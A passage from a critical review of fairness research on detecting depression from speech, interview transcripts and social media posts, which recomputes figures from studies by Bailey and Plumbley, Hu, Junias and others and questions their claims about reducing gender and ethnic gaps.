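*Hierarchical Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Depression Detection from Speech* (2025) gives the same totals, 57 depressed people among 189. But Junias and colleagues, who worked with transcripts of the same interviews, counted 42 among 186.

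A rule that ignored the voice and labeled every woman depressed and every man healthy would correctly identify 17 of the 31 depressed people in the training set and 49 of the 76 healthy ones. Its balanced accuracy would be 60%, which is respectable in this field. The same rule would reach only 53% on the validation set and 49% on the test set, where women and men are depressed about equally often. A learning algorithm is fitted only to the training set, so it can improve its accuracy there by learning this shortcut, even though the shortcut is nearly useless on the other two sets.

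The imbalance could be due to chance in who was recruited. Yang, El-Attar and Chaspari (2024), in *Deconstructing demographic bias in speech-based machine learning models for digital health*, tested the difference between 39% and 22%, and it just missed statistical significance (p = 0.066). The algorithm is still fitted to the people in the dataset, whether or not they resemble the population.

### Balancing the training set

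Bailey and Plumbley tested what happens when the shortcut no longer helps. They rebuilt DepAudioNet, one of the better voice-only systems from the 2016 competition, from its published description. Its input is a mel-spectrogram with 40 frequency bands and 64-millisecond windows. The system trims every recording to the length of the shortest and splits it into segments of just under four seconds. One part of the neural network then detects local patterns in each segment, and another part tracks them over time.

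To test their suspicion that the mel-spectrogram acts as a proxy for gender, they built a second model that learns its own filters from the raw sound wave. They kept the window length the same so that the rest of the network would not have to change, and also tried a version with an extra layer of filters. A sound wave contains all the information in its spectrogram, including pitch, so the raw-audio model could learn the same shortcut.

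Bailey and Plumbley balanced the training set by sub-sampling, which made depression equally common in both genders by discarding data. They divided the set into depressed women, healthy women, depressed men and healthy men. The smallest group was the 14 depressed men, so they drew 14 recordings at random from each of the other groups and retrained the models on the resulting 56.

The spectrogram model's F1 score on the validation set, averaged over the depressed and healthy classes, fell from 0.627 to 0.539. Bailey and Plumbley concluded that gender bias in the data can lead researchers to overstate their models' performance.

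The loss of training data probably doesn't explain why the model got worse after balancing by gender. DepAudioNet already discards healthy recordings until they are as few as the depressed ones, which leaves about 62 of the 107, and balancing by gender removed only about six more. The raw-audio models with one layer of filters lost just as many recordings, yet their scores rose slightly.

Losing gender as a shortcut doesn't explain the fall well either. On the validation set, flagging every woman as depressed gives an average F1 of 0.51 and tossing a coin gives about 0.49, so gender can have contributed little to the original 0.627. With so few recordings, the score may depend more on which ones the random draw kept than on how many. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the draw many times and compare the results with those from equally small training sets chosen without regard to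 gender.

The separate scores for women and men are better evidence that the models had used gender. The table gives F1 for the depressed class alone, before and after balancing. Each model appears twice because Bailey and Plumbley trained it with two schedules for reducing the learning rate, which controls how much the network changes at each step.

| Model | Depressed women | Depressed men | Overall average |
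|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrogram, faster schedule | 0.619 → 0.397 | 0.279 → 0.264 | 0.627 → 0.539 |
| Spectrogram, slower schedule | 0.641 → 0.449 | 0.277 → 0.324 | 0.634 → 0.549 |
| Raw audio, one layer, faster | 0.537 → 0.470 | 0.417 → 0.502 | 0.604 → 0.609 |
| Raw audio, one layer, slower | 0.547 → 0.418 | 0.471 → 0.555 | 0.619 → 0.641 |
| Raw audio, two layers, faster | 0.582 → 0.419 | 0.387 → 0.507 | 0.648 → 0.617 |
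| Raw audio, two layers, slower | 0.615 → 0.462 | 0.267 → 0.598 | 0.658 → 0.630 |

The scores for depressed women and healthy men fell in all six versions, while the score for depressed men rose in five. This is what one would expect if the models had flagged women too often and men too rarely, and balancing had corrected both tendencies.

The raw-audio models seem to have used gender as well. They show the same shift, and for men it is larger than in the spectrogram models. Their overall score changed less, partly because gains for men offset losses for women, so the smaller change does not by itself show that raw audio is more robust to gender bias, as Bailey and Plumbley suggest it may be.

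All these scores for men depend on five depressed men. A model that detected one of the five and falsely flagged one healthy man would have an F1 of 0.29, close to the spectrogram model's score. Detecting one more depressed man would raise its F1 to 0.50. The six versions also share the same 35 validation participants, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among six separate studies would be.

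Some earlier teams trained one model for women and another for men, and reported better results than with a single model. According to Bailey and Plumbley, those teams gave no sign of having noticed the imbalance. Separate models can't use gender to distinguish between people, but each has only about half the data. Each can also learn its own group's base rate, so the women's model may still flag people more readily than the men's.

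### Removing gender from the features

Yang and colleagues kept all 107 people in the training set and changed the features instead. They calculated the 88 eGeMAPS features for each of 16,906 utterances and identified the 20 most indicative of depression. Eleven of these also differed significantly between women and men. The top five were four measures of pitch and the bandwidth of the third formant, a resonance of the throat and mouth. All five were also among the 20 features most indicative of gender.

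Pitch may rank high partly because of the imbalance. Because the women in this set have higher depression scores on average, a feature that measured only gender would have a correlation of about 0.17 with the PHQ-8 score and account for almost 3% of its variation. Gender alone could therefore produce a link at least as strong as the one that *Using voice analysis as an early indicator of risk for depression* found between mood and pitch. Ranking the features separately for women and men would show which ones still indicate depression when gender is held constant.

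With all 88 original features, Yang's neural network had a balanced accuracy of 52.8% for women and 49.9% for men. There was no significant gender gap, but only because the model flagged just one of the 44 women and one of the 63 men. Choosing the features most related to depression, or dropping those most related to gender, raised balanced accuracy somewhat, but the models still flagged fewer than 7% of women and 1% of men.

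The researchers then tried adversarial training. They used an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input through a narrow layer and then tries to reconstruct it. They attached two classifiers to the narrow layer, one to predict whether the speaker is depressed and one to predict the speaker's gender. They trained the autoencoder to make the depression predictions as accurate as possible and the gender predictions as inaccurate as possible. If this succeeds, the transformed features still carry information about depression but no longer reveal gender. A separate network then uses these features to predict depression.

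Using the 10 features most related to depression gave the best balance. After the transformation, balanced accuracy was 65.4% for women and 63.0% for men, and the detection rates differed by 2.4 percentage points. The published significance tests imply that this version flagged 14 of the 44 women and 20 of the 63 men, or 32% of each group. According to the questionnaires, 39% of the women and 22% of the men were depressed. The transformation removed this difference from the predictions, and whether that is fair depends on whether the difference is real.

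Other versions did much worse for men. When Yang and colleagues removed the 10 features most indicative of gender before the transformation, the model flagged 49 of the 63 men as depressed, although only 14 were. The way they combined utterances may have contributed. The network judged each utterance separately and flagged a person if any one was positive. With about 158 utterances per person, even a low error rate per utterance can lead to a false alarm.

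The best result may not hold up elsewhere. Yang and colleagues compared 13 sets of transformed features on the same 107 people, and the most favourable of 13 results is probably partly luck. Detecting one more depressed person would change a group's detection rate by six or seven percentage points, which is more than the whole remaining gap. The gain in accuracy also may not come from removing gender information, because the autoencoder learned from the depression labels too. Training the same autoencoder without the gender classifier would separate the two effects.

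*Domain Adversarial Training for Mitigating Gender Bias in Speech-based Mental Health Detection* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to the extended corpus, E-DAIC, using three large networks pretrained on unlabelled speech: wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM. A classifier again predicted the speaker's gender from the network's internal features. During training, the software reversed the sign of the corrections that would have helped this classifier, which pushed the speech network towards features that reveal less about gender. In a plot of the features, women and men formed separate clusters before this training and mixed more afterwards, though some clustering remained.

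Kim and colleagues report that the method narrowed the gender gap and raised the average F1 by up to 13 percentage points, but their results by gender don't support either claim well. For wav2vec 2.0, F1 for depressed speech rose from 0.22 to 0.26 for men and from 0.62 to 0.64 for women, so the gap hardly changed. Most of that gap probably reflects the test data, in which 74% of the short clips of women came from depressed speakers, compared with only 19% of those of men. Labelling every clip as depressed would give an F1 of 0.85 for women and 0.32 for men, both higher than the trained model's scores.

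The 13-point gain was for HuBERT, whose published figures conflict. After adversarial training, its F1 for depressed speech is 0.58 overall, but 0.34 for men and 0.49 for women. An overall F1 always lies between the two groups' scores, so these numbers can't all come from the same predictions. WavLM's results conflict in the same way.

Even when adversarial training works as intended, it may hide information without deleting it. Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, used it on DAIC-WOZ to remove speaker identity from a model's features. Before the correction, the model could identify which of 38 people was speaking 91% of the time. Afterwards it was still right 67% of the time, compared with less than 3% for guessing. Gender is easier to recognise than a particular person, so researchers should always test whether a new classifier can still recover gender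 from the corrected features.

### Subtracting the effect of gender

Hu and colleagues argue that balancing the data or altering the features does not change how the model uses gender. In their causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show what influences what, gender affects the prediction by two paths. One runs through a feature that combines gender with the voice. They regard this path as legitimate, since the same pitch can mean something different in a woman and in a man. The other runs directly from gender to the prediction. They define this direct effect as the bias and try to subtract it.

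The system has two branches. One receives only the person's gender and learns how much gender alone predicts depression in the training data. The other receives both the voice and the gender. During training, the system adds the two outputs and learns to predict the label from the sum. For a new person, it calculates the result twice, once normally and once with the output of the voice branch replaced by a constant that stands for "no information". The second result is counterfactual, because it is what the model would predict from the person's gender alone. The system then subtracts the second result from the first.

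Suppose the voice branch adds 0.7 to the depression scores of both a woman and a man, while the gender branch adds 0.5 for women and subtracts 0.5 for men. The full scores are 1.2 for the woman and 0.2 for the man. With the voice branch set to zero, the scores are 0.5 and −0.5. Subtracting these from the full scores leaves 0.7 for both. The real system passes each sum through a curved function before subtracting, so the gender effect does not cancel exactly.

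The method removes only what the gender branch has learned. If the voice branch has also learned to rate high-pitched speakers as more likely to be depressed because they are probably women, the method leaves that shortcut in place, since its graph treats every effect that passes through the voice as legitimate.

Hu and colleagues trained on the 142 people in the combined training and validation sets and tested on the remaining 47. They compared their counterfactual correction with sub-sampling and with data augmentation, which creates artificial examples by blending the features of two real people of the same gender and label. Without correction, their first model had a disparate impact of 2.635, so it flagged women more than two and a half times as often as men. The counterfactual correction lowered this ratio to 0.719, and raised the men's F1 from 0.582 to 0.654 and overall accuracy from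 68.1% to 70.2%.

On 47 people, that rise in accuracy is one person. The published scores also allow a reader to work out how many people each version flagged:

| Correction | Depressed women detected | Depressed men detected | Healthy women flagged | Healthy men flagged | Disparate impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 6 of 17 | 2 of 16 | 2.635 |
| Sub-sampling | 3 of 7 | 3 of 7 | 4 of 17 | 4 of 16 | 0.958 |
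| Data augmentation | 5 of 7 | 3 of 7 | 5 of 17 | 4 of 16 | 1.369 |
| Counterfactual | 3 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 3 of 17 | 4 of 16 | 0.719 |

The counterfactual version detected two more depressed men than the uncorrected model but two fewer depressed women, so both versions found seven of the 14 depressed people. The only net improvement was one fewer false alarm. The men's F1 rose, but that score does not measure the decline in detection among women.

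A disparate impact of 0.719 means that the corrected model flags men more often than women. Because the two groups in this test set are depressed almost equally often, a perfect detector would have a disparate impact of 0.958. Sub-sampling, the simpler method, did better on equality. It reached exactly 0.958 and detected the same number of women and men, though it found one fewer depressed person in total. Hu and colleagues prefer their own method because it was the most accurate and was less biased than the uncorrected model, but it classified two more people correctly than sub-sampling did.

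The uncorrected model also shows that similar accuracy can hide a gap in detection. It classified 16 of 24 women and 16 of 23 men correctly, a difference of three percentage points, but its detection rate was 43 points higher for women. Most of its errors with women were false alarms, while most of its errors with men were missed cases. The 43-point gap is uncertain because each group included only seven depressed people. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 7 points in the men's favour to 72 points in the women's.

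Hu and colleagues repeated the comparison with a second, more accurate model and found a similar shift. The model detected six of the seven depressed women and four of the seven depressed men without correction, and five women and six men with the counterfactual correction. Disparate impact fell from 1.917 to 0.745, again passing 1, the point of equality, while sub-sampling gave 0.839. The similar results make it less likely that the change in direction was specific to one network, but both models were tested on the same 47 people.

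Gender barely predicts depression in this test set, so the set suits a method that removes gender's direct effect. In a clinic where women are depressed twice as often as men, removing that effect would discard useful information and probably lower overall accuracy. Hu and colleagues call the link between gender and depression spurious, yet they also cite evidence that depression is about twice as common in women. A developer may still decide that gender should not count for or against a diagnosis, but that is a judgement about fairness, and it is built into the causal graph from the start.

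### Studies from 2026

Yeh and colleagues showed that a voice model can score well while learning little about depression. They trained models on short speech clips from DAIC-WOZ in two ways, using the same amount of training data and the same test clips. A wav2vec 2.0 model was 97.7% accurate when its training data included other clips from the people in the test, largely because it had learned to recognise their voices and match them to their labels. When all the test speakers were new, accuracy fell to 58.7%. In the corpus as a whole, labelling everyone healthy would be correct for about 70% of people.

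If the same speakers appear in a classifier's training and test data, a gender gap in its scores would show whose voices are easier to recognise rather than whose depression is easier to detect. Bailey and Plumbley, Yang and colleagues, and Hu and colleagues all kept their test speakers out of the training data. Their scores are lower than the accuracies above 90% published elsewhere, but more believable.

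With new speakers, the gap does not always favour the same gender. In *A Fair and Transparent Framework for Speech-Based Depression Detection*, Estevez, Ortega and Miguel (2026) trained small models on the extended corpus and tried several ways of choosing 15 voice features. Their best model was 82% accurate. For each gender, they divided the model's error rate by the error rate from always guessing that gender's more common label, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than that guess. The best model scored 0.40 for men and 0.64 for women, which corresponds to about three mistakes among 30 men and six among 24 women.

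Another way of choosing the features reversed the gap, with 1.05 for men and 0.93 for women, though neither score differs much from guessing. Estevez and colleagues warn that such small and uneven groups can produce apparent bias by chance. Their measure also counts missed cases and false alarms alike, so the higher score for women under the earlier method doesn't mean the model missed more depressed women.

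A Brazilian study found a gap in the other direction. *ML-based detection of depressive profile through voice analysis in WhatsApp™ audio messages* (Otani, Aguiar and colleagues, 2026) tested seven kinds of model on 74 people whose diagnoses came from structured psychiatric interviews. The best accuracy was 91.7% for women and 80% for men. The test group had similar numbers of women and men, but the training group had 67 women and only 19 men, eight of whom were depressed. Otani and colleagues think this imbalance probably explains the gap.

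They did not test that explanation by changing the number of men in the training data. Another possible explanation is the speaking task. When participants described their past week, the best model for women detected 93% of the depressed women and 75% of the depressed men. When they only counted from one to ten, the best accuracies were closer, at 84% for women and 80% for men. Otani and colleagues suggest that men may find it harder to express feelings aloud. If so, adding more recordings of men would not close the whole gap. All these figures are somewhat optimistic because the best of seven models was chosen separately for each gender and task.

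Some researchers give gender a larger role in the model instead of removing it. Xing, He and colleagues (2026), in *A gender-emotion interaction multi-task network for depression recognition*, trained a network on German recordings to recognise gender and emotion as well as depression, and used what it learned about gender to help predict depression. They reason that a model with information about the speaker's gender can separate an ordinarily low male voice from one lowered by depression. Adding the gender task raised accuracy from 77.5% to 79.2%. They take this as a sign that the model became less biased, but they report no separate results for women and men. The same gain could come from the network learning which gender was depressed more often in the recordings.

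The Kintsugi Depression/Anxiety Model, an open-source system trained on calls from about 35,000 people, has the largest training set of the voice models tested on DAIC-WOZ by gender. In *Cross-Domain Transfer of Depression Voice Biomarkers Depends on the Outcome Instrument*, Wiley, Schwoebel and colleagues (2026) applied it to the interviews without further training, so they could test it on the whole corpus. The area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen depressed person a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, was 0.708 for men and 0.657 for women. This difference is well within the range of chance (p ≈ 0.56). The figures were almost the same on the extended corpus, but the two corpora share many participants.

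AUC does not depend on the base rate, so it allows a fairer comparison than F1. However, it does not reflect the threshold developers set for flagging someone. If the model gave all women slightly higher scores than men, its AUC within each gender would stay the same, but a single threshold would produce more false alarms among women and more missed cases among men.

Wiley and colleagues found a difference of that kind in another model, which they had trained only on pregnant women. On the DAIC-WOZ and E-DAIC interviews, its depression score hardly separated depressed from healthy people, with AUCs of 0.51 and 0.48, but it separated women from men with an AUC of 0.62 to 0.63. The training data included no men, so the model can't have learned that women are depressed more often than men. Its score differed between the sexes because the voice features themselves differ. Balancing the number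 of depressed women and men in the training data would have been impossible, and it would not have fixed this difference.

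## Gender and ethnicity gaps in detecting depression from interview transcripts

Transcripts don't record pitch or loudness, so models that read them can't use the features that most clearly separate women's voices from men's. Junias and colleagues tested whether a gender gap remains in models that read the DAIC-WOZ transcripts, and also compared African American, Hispanic and White participants. They fine-tuned (further trained) one model, Mental-RoBERTa, on the interviews after it had been pretrained on text about mental health. They gave the other, GPT-4o-mini, only instructions and a few labelled examples.

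| Group | Depressed | Total | Share depressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 23 | 85 | 27% |
| Men | 19 | 101 | 19% |
| White | 21 | 78 | 27% |
| African American | 9 | 51 | 18% |
| Hispanic | 3 | 28 | 11% |

The three ethnic groups add up to 157 people, but Junias and colleagues give a total of 184. Participants of other ethnicities may account for the missing 27. It is also unclear whether the group sizes include people with depression. Junias and colleagues first describe the 51, 28 and 78 as participants without depression, which would bring the total to 190, more people than the corpus has. Later they describe the Hispanic group as 3 depressed people out of 28, and the table follows that reading.

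The number of depressed people is also 15 below the usual count for the corpus. According to Hu and colleagues, the training and validation sets alone contain 24 depressed women and 19 depressed men, almost the same numbers as in the table. The competition organisers originally withheld the labels for the 47 people in the test set. The counts of healthy people also fit if Junias and colleagues treated all 47 as healthy. In that case, 14 depressed people, seven women and seven men, had the wrong label, and any of them correctly flagged as depressed were counted as false alarms.

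### The fine-tuned model

The interviews are too long for Mental-RoBERTa to read at once, so Junias and colleagues split each transcript into 300-word chunks that overlapped by 80 words, keeping each question with its answer. The model classified each chunk, and the majority label became the person's result. Someone who spoke about hopelessness in three chunks out of ten could therefore be classified as not depressed, even if the model classified those three chunks as depressed.

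They tested with five-fold cross-validation. They divided the participants into five parts with similar shares of depressed people, trained on four parts and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had been the test set. No one was in both the training and test data in the same round.

It detected 39% of the depressed men and 53% of the depressed women, or about seven of 19 men and 12 of 23 women. Because these groups are small, the 95% confidence interval for the gap ranges from a detection rate about 14 points higher for men to one 41 points higher for women.

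The model detected 71% of depressed White participants, 46% of depressed African American participants and none of the three depressed Hispanic participants. Three people are too few to rule out a true detection rate as high as about 71%, which would match the White rate. The African American figure represents about four people out of nine, with an interval from 19% to 73%.

The published scores imply that the model wrongly flagged about 20% of healthy White participants, 4% of healthy African American participants and no healthy Hispanic participants. It was therefore more likely to flag White participants whether or not they were depressed, which partly explains the detection gap. The gap in balanced accuracy was much smaller, at 75% for White and 71% for African American participants. Junias and colleagues write that African American participants scored lower on every measure, but their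 table shows higher precision for African American participants (71%) than for White participants (55%).

Junias and colleagues read some of the misclassified interviews. They suggest that the model flagged one healthy man because he made religious remarks about evil in the world, and one healthy Hispanic participant because of informal or vague phrases. They did not change the phrases and rerun the model, so these explanations are guesses. The second example may come from a corrected version of the model, since the uncorrected model's scores imply that it flagged no Hispanic participants.

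Some of the model's information may have come from the interviewer, because the chunks included Ellie's questions and a human operator chose her follow-ups after hearing the participant's answers. In *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, Lin (2026) gave 11 language models only the interviewer's side of the same conversations. The typical model had an AUC of 0.59, slightly better than the 0.50 expected by chance. If the operator followed up differently with women and men, a model could learn that difference too.

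### Two corrective losses

Junias and colleagues tried to narrow the gaps by changing the loss, the quantity that the learning algorithm is designed to minimize. The usual loss for this task is cross-entropy, which for each person equals −ln(q), where q is the probability the model gave to the correct label. The loss is 0.11 when q is 0.9 and 2.30 when q is 0.1, so confident mistakes increase it sharply.

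Their worst-group loss considers only the group with the highest average cross-entropy:

L = max over groups s of L(s).

If the average loss is 0.5 for women and 0.8 for men, the algorithm's overall loss is 0.8, and it can reduce this only by improving its predictions for men. Once the men's average falls below the women's, the overall loss depends on the predictions for women instead.

The fairness-regularised loss keeps the ordinary loss and adds a penalty for the largest difference between any two groups:

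L = L(base) + λ × max over pairs i, j of |L(i) − L(j)|.

The number λ sets the weight of the penalty. A weakness of this formula is that the algorithm can shrink the difference by making predictions worse for the group that does best. If the base loss is an average over everyone, this lowers the total loss whenever that group's share of the data is smaller than λ. For example, a group might make up 18% of the data, about the Hispanic share here, and have a loss of 0.3, while everyone else has a loss of 0.6. With λ at 0.3, the total is 0.546 + 0.09 = 0.636. If the small group's loss rises to 0.6, the penalty disappears and the total falls to 0.600, although nobody's prediction has improved.

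Junias and colleagues tried values of λ from 0.2 to 0.4 and kept the one that gave the smallest gap in detection rates on validation data. That criterion has a similar flaw, because a model that flags everyone has a 100% detection rate in every group and therefore no gap.

The next table gives the detection rate in each cell, followed by the false alarm rate calculated from the published scores.

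| Group | Before correction | Worst-group loss | Fairness-regularised loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 39% / 5% | 73% / 32% | 77% / 65% |
| Women | 53% / 8% | 82% / 35% | 81% / 63% |
| White | 71% / 20% | 63% / 33% | 98% / 84% |
| African American | 46% / 4% | 74% / 29% | 98% / 85% |
| Hispanic | 0% / 0% | 88% / 31% | 100% / 84% |

The fairness-regularised loss brought the ethnic groups' detection rates to between 98% and 100%, but only because the model flagged almost everyone. About 84% of healthy people got a false alarm, and balanced accuracy fell to between 57% and 58%, not far above chance. Junias and colleagues measure fairness by the detection gap alone, so the model's fairness scores were nearly perfect, at 0.98 for the Hispanic–White comparison and almost 1.00 for African American–White.

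The worst-group loss produced a more useful model. Balanced accuracy rose from 67% to 70% for men and stayed at 73% for women, and the gap between their detection rates narrowed from 14 points to 8. The order of the ethnic groups reversed, and the detection rate was now highest for Hispanic participants and lowest for White participants. Balanced accuracy for White participants fell from 75% to 65%, so part of the greater equality came from worse performance for this group.

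It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the loss itself. For the gender comparison, Junias and colleagues combined both losses with sub-sampling, the method Bailey and Plumbley had used on voices, and kept 19 people in each combination of gender and label. A model trained on data in which half the people are depressed will flag more people as depressed, whichever loss is used. Junias and colleagues do not report results for balanced data with the ordinary loss, which would separate the two effects.

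The corrected models also seem to have been tested on a different selection of people from the uncorrected model. Precision, detection rate and balanced accuracy together determine what share of a test set is depressed. For the uncorrected model, they imply that about 28% of women and 18% of men were depressed, close to the stated counts, but for both corrected models they imply half of each gender. The implied share of depressed White participants also rises, from about 26% to between 45% and 49%, although Junias and colleagues did not balance the data by ethnicity. Changes in precision after correction therefore mean little, and some of the other changes may be due to the different selection of people.

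### Prompting GPT-4o-mini

With GPT-4o-mini, Junias and colleagues changed the prompt instead of the training. In the unguided prompt, they asked the model for a 0 or a 1 based only on the language of the conversation. A guided prompt added cues such as first-person pronouns, negative emotion, repetition and a preference for the past tense. A third added an ethical instruction to avoid stereotypes and treat people equally regardless of gender, race and other protected characteristics. Each prompt included one, three or five labeled example interviews, and the team repeated every combination 20 times with different examples.

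| Prompt | Men detected | Women detected | Healthy men flagged | Healthy women flagged | Precision, men | Precision, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided, 1 example | 74% | 81% | 36% | 23% | 38% | 67% |
| Guided, 1 example | 80% | 85% | 40% | 29% | 38% | 63% |
| Ethical, 1 example | 78% | 81% | 38% | 27% | 38% | 63% |
| Unguided, 5 examples | 77% | 79% | 39% | 25% | 34% | 64% |
| Guided, 5 examples | 87% | 92% | 61% | 54% | 29% | 50% |
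| Ethical, 5 examples | 88% | 87% | 58% | 49% | 30% | 52% |

The gender gap in detection was 7 points with the unguided prompt and one example, half the gap of the uncorrected fine-tuned model. With three or five examples, it was at most 5 points. But the model's flags were still much less reliable for men. With the unguided prompt and one example, 67% of the women the model flagged were depressed, compared with 38% of the men it flagged.

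Roughly half of that difference arises because depression was less common among the men. If it had been as common as among the women, the men's precision would have been about 54%. But the false alarm rates, again calculated from the published scores, were also higher for men than for women in all nine versions of the GPT-4o-mini prompt. Hu and colleagues found the reverse in their uncorrected voice models.

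Junias and colleagues credit the ethical instruction with reducing gender bias when the prompt contained one example. They write that the detection gap was statistically significant with the other two prompts but not with the ethical one. However, their table gives p = 0.070 and p = 0.088 for the other two, so none of the three gaps was significant by the usual standard. The ethical instruction narrowed the gap to 3 points, from 5 with the guided prompt, mainly because the model detected one fewer depressed woman out of 23.

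For ethnicity, Junias and colleagues report only balanced accuracy and the size of the detection gap:

| Unguided prompt | African American | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 example | 84% | 69% | 66% |
| 3 examples | 81% | 69% | 64% |
| 5 examples | 81% | 63% | 67% |

African American participants had the highest balanced accuracy with every prompt. Lower accuracy for them would have been less surprising, because earlier research had found that the words associated with depression on social media differ by race. Only nine African American participants were depressed, so detecting one more or one fewer changes the group's balanced accuracy by more than 5 points, but that is too little to account for the whole lead. With the one-example prompt, detection differed by 26 points between African American and White participants. Junias and colleagues don't report which group this gap favoured,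 but the balanced accuracies suggest it was African American participants.

Adding the ethical instruction to the guided prompt changed balanced accuracy by no more than 3 points in any ethnic group and the detection gaps by no more than 4 points. The detection gap between Hispanic and White participants shrank from 13 points to 1 when the unguided prompt contained five examples instead of one, but balanced accuracy for Hispanic participants fell from 69% to 63%.

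Junias and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o-mini was more accurate and less biased by gender than the fine-tuned model, but the two may not have been tested on the same people. GPT-4o-mini's scores imply that about 37% of the women and 23% of the men in its test were depressed, which fits a test on only the training and validation sets. If the fine-tuned model was also tested on the 47 people who seem to have been labelled healthy by default, its test labels were less reliable, which could explain part of GPT-4o-mini's advantage.

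### Newer studies of language models

Testing a single model with three prompts shows little about how much a gender gap depends on the set-up. Lin created 880 set-ups from 11 openly available models by varying the instructions, the answer format, the scoring and whether the model read the whole conversation or only the participant's words. Each set-up estimated PHQ-8 scores for all 189 DAIC-WOZ participants. Based on the participants' own answers, the women scored a fifth of a standard deviation higher than the men, which was not statistically significant. In 16% of the set-ups, the estimated scores were higher for men than for women. In 14%, the estimates differed significantly by gender, although the participants' own answers did not.

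The share of people flagged ranged from none to all. In their typical set-ups, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B would flag 24 and 80 out of 100 people respectively, despite having nearly the same AUC. Even reversing the answer letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", changed the share flagged by a median of 21 percentage points. Detection gaps are hard to interpret when models differ this much, because a model that flags nearly everyone will have a small gap for the same reason as the fairness-regularised model.

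Lin corrected much of this by using 40 participants with known scores to reset each model's threshold, which raised average accuracy from 61% to 75%. Each model still had one threshold for everyone, so any tendency to score one gender too high would remain. Talkativeness could cause such a tendency. Among people with the same PHQ-8 score, the models flagged those who spoke more at a higher rate, so if one group talks more in interviews, its members would get more false alarms. Lin's models had at most 21 billion parameters and answered without reasoning first, so larger models may be steadier.

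*When Symptoms Are Not Enough* (Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues, 2026) used better labels and more participants. Zhu and colleagues gave five language models transcripts of interviews with 555 adults, 81 of whom had major depression according to a separate structured clinical interview. The transcribed interviews were about stressful experiences, coping and support, and the interviewers did not ask about symptoms. All five models, which received no examples, classified men more accurately than women, and White participants more accurately than participants of other ethnicities, whom Zhu and colleagues combined into one group because the separate groups were small.

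| Model | Men | Women | White | Non-White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 91% | 82% | 86% | 82% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 87% | 82% | 84% | 81% |
| LLaMA 3 | 89% | 72% | 81% | 74% |
| DeepSeek | 85% | 72% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 79% | 74% | 76% | 68% |

These are overall accuracies, which can differ simply because depression is more common in one group. A model that flagged nobody would have been right for 85% of the whole sample, about as often as the two best models. If 18% of the women and 11% of the men were depressed, it would have been 82% accurate for women and 89% for men, close to GPT-4.1 Mini's actual results. LLaMA 3's gap of 17 points is harder to explain this way. If its error rates were the same for both groups, depression would have to be at least 17 points more common in the women, such as 23% against 6%. LLaMA 3 therefore probably made more errors of some kind with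 women, but accuracy alone can't show whether it missed depressed women or flagged healthy ones.

The ethnic differences, of 3 to 8 points, are less certain. The non-White group had only about 120 people, and none of the five differences is clearly larger than chance would produce. The agreement among the five models adds little evidence, because they all used the same interviews.

Zhu and colleagues also examined the explanations that GPT-4.1 Mini wrote before each answer. These mentioned disrupted work or daily life less often when the model missed a depressed person than when it detected one. The model might therefore miss depression more often in a group whose members tend to describe how they cope rather than what they can no longer do. Zhu and colleagues did not compare the explanations by gender or ethnicity, and they caution that such explanations may not reflect how the model reached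 its answer.

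## Race and gender in detecting depression from social media posts

Social media posts offer far more text per person than recorded interviews, where everyone answers much the same questions and the researchers know who is speaking. But people choose what to post and for whom, and researchers often have to guess the writers' race and gender from the posts.

Aguirre, Harrigian and Dredze (2021), in *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media*, tested depression classifiers on two collections of tweets. CLPsych has 475 people who had tweeted that they had been diagnosed with depression and 475 controls. Multitask has 1,400 of each. A follow-up study, *Qualitative Analysis of Depression Models by Demographics* (Aguirre and Dredze, 2021), reports that the two sets share 110 people. Reviewers removed statements that did not look genuine, but nobody verified the diagnoses,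 and some controls may have been depressed without saying so. Aguirre and colleagues cite evidence that Black and Hispanic Americans are less likely than White Americans to get treatment for depression, so labels that depend on a diagnosis may miss depressed people in these groups more often.

### Guessing race and gender from tweets

Neither collection recorded race. Aguirre and colleagues estimated it with a program that classifies people as White, Black, Asian or Hispanic based on the words they use. The program was right 82.3% of the time on its own test data, and a similar one for gender was right 83.3% of the time. To reduce errors, the team kept only users whose most likely category had an estimated probability above 95%.

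Aguirre and colleagues then compared the remaining users with the mix that surveys of depression and of Twitter's American users would predict. Both collections had too many women and White people and too few Hispanic people. The training part of CLPsych had no Hispanic men at all. Because the minority groups were so small, the researchers combined them into one group, people of colour, which can hide differences between, say, Black and Asian users.

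Errors in the inferred labels can hide a gap in detection rates. Suppose a dataset has 800 White people and 200 people of colour, and a model detects depression in 80% of the depressed White people and 60% of the depressed people of colour. If the program that infers race is right 82% of the time for both groups, it will label 308 people as people of colour, but 144 of them will be White. The measured detection rates will be about 79% and 69%, so the gap will appear to be about 10 percentage points instead of 20.

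The 95% rule reduces this mixing but may distort the comparison in another way, because it favours people whose vocabulary is most typical of their group, and the depression classifier uses the same vocabulary. Aguirre and colleagues tried two alternatives: inferring race and depression from separate tweets, and inferring race and gender from users' names. The 95% rule gave the largest performance gaps, perhaps because it removed more errors or because it selected unusual people.

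The demographic makeup of CLPsych also looked different when the team used names. Among the 622 users whose names they could recover, Black people and men were over-represented, and White people and women were under-represented. The only finding common to every method was that Hispanic users were under-represented. Aguirre and Dredze later found more signs of wrong labels, such as tweets in Arabic from users the program had classed as White women.

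### Opposite results in two collections

The classifiers used logistic regression, which adds up weighted features. The features included word frequencies, embeddings, automatically discovered topics and counts from Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a dictionary that sorts words into categories such as anger and anxiety. Aguirre and colleagues retrained each classifier 100 times on different random selections of users and averaged the F1 scores.

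| Group | CLPsych | Multitask |
|---|---|---|
| White women | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Women of colour | 0.41 | 0.91 |
| White men | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Men of colour | 0.76 | 0.45 |

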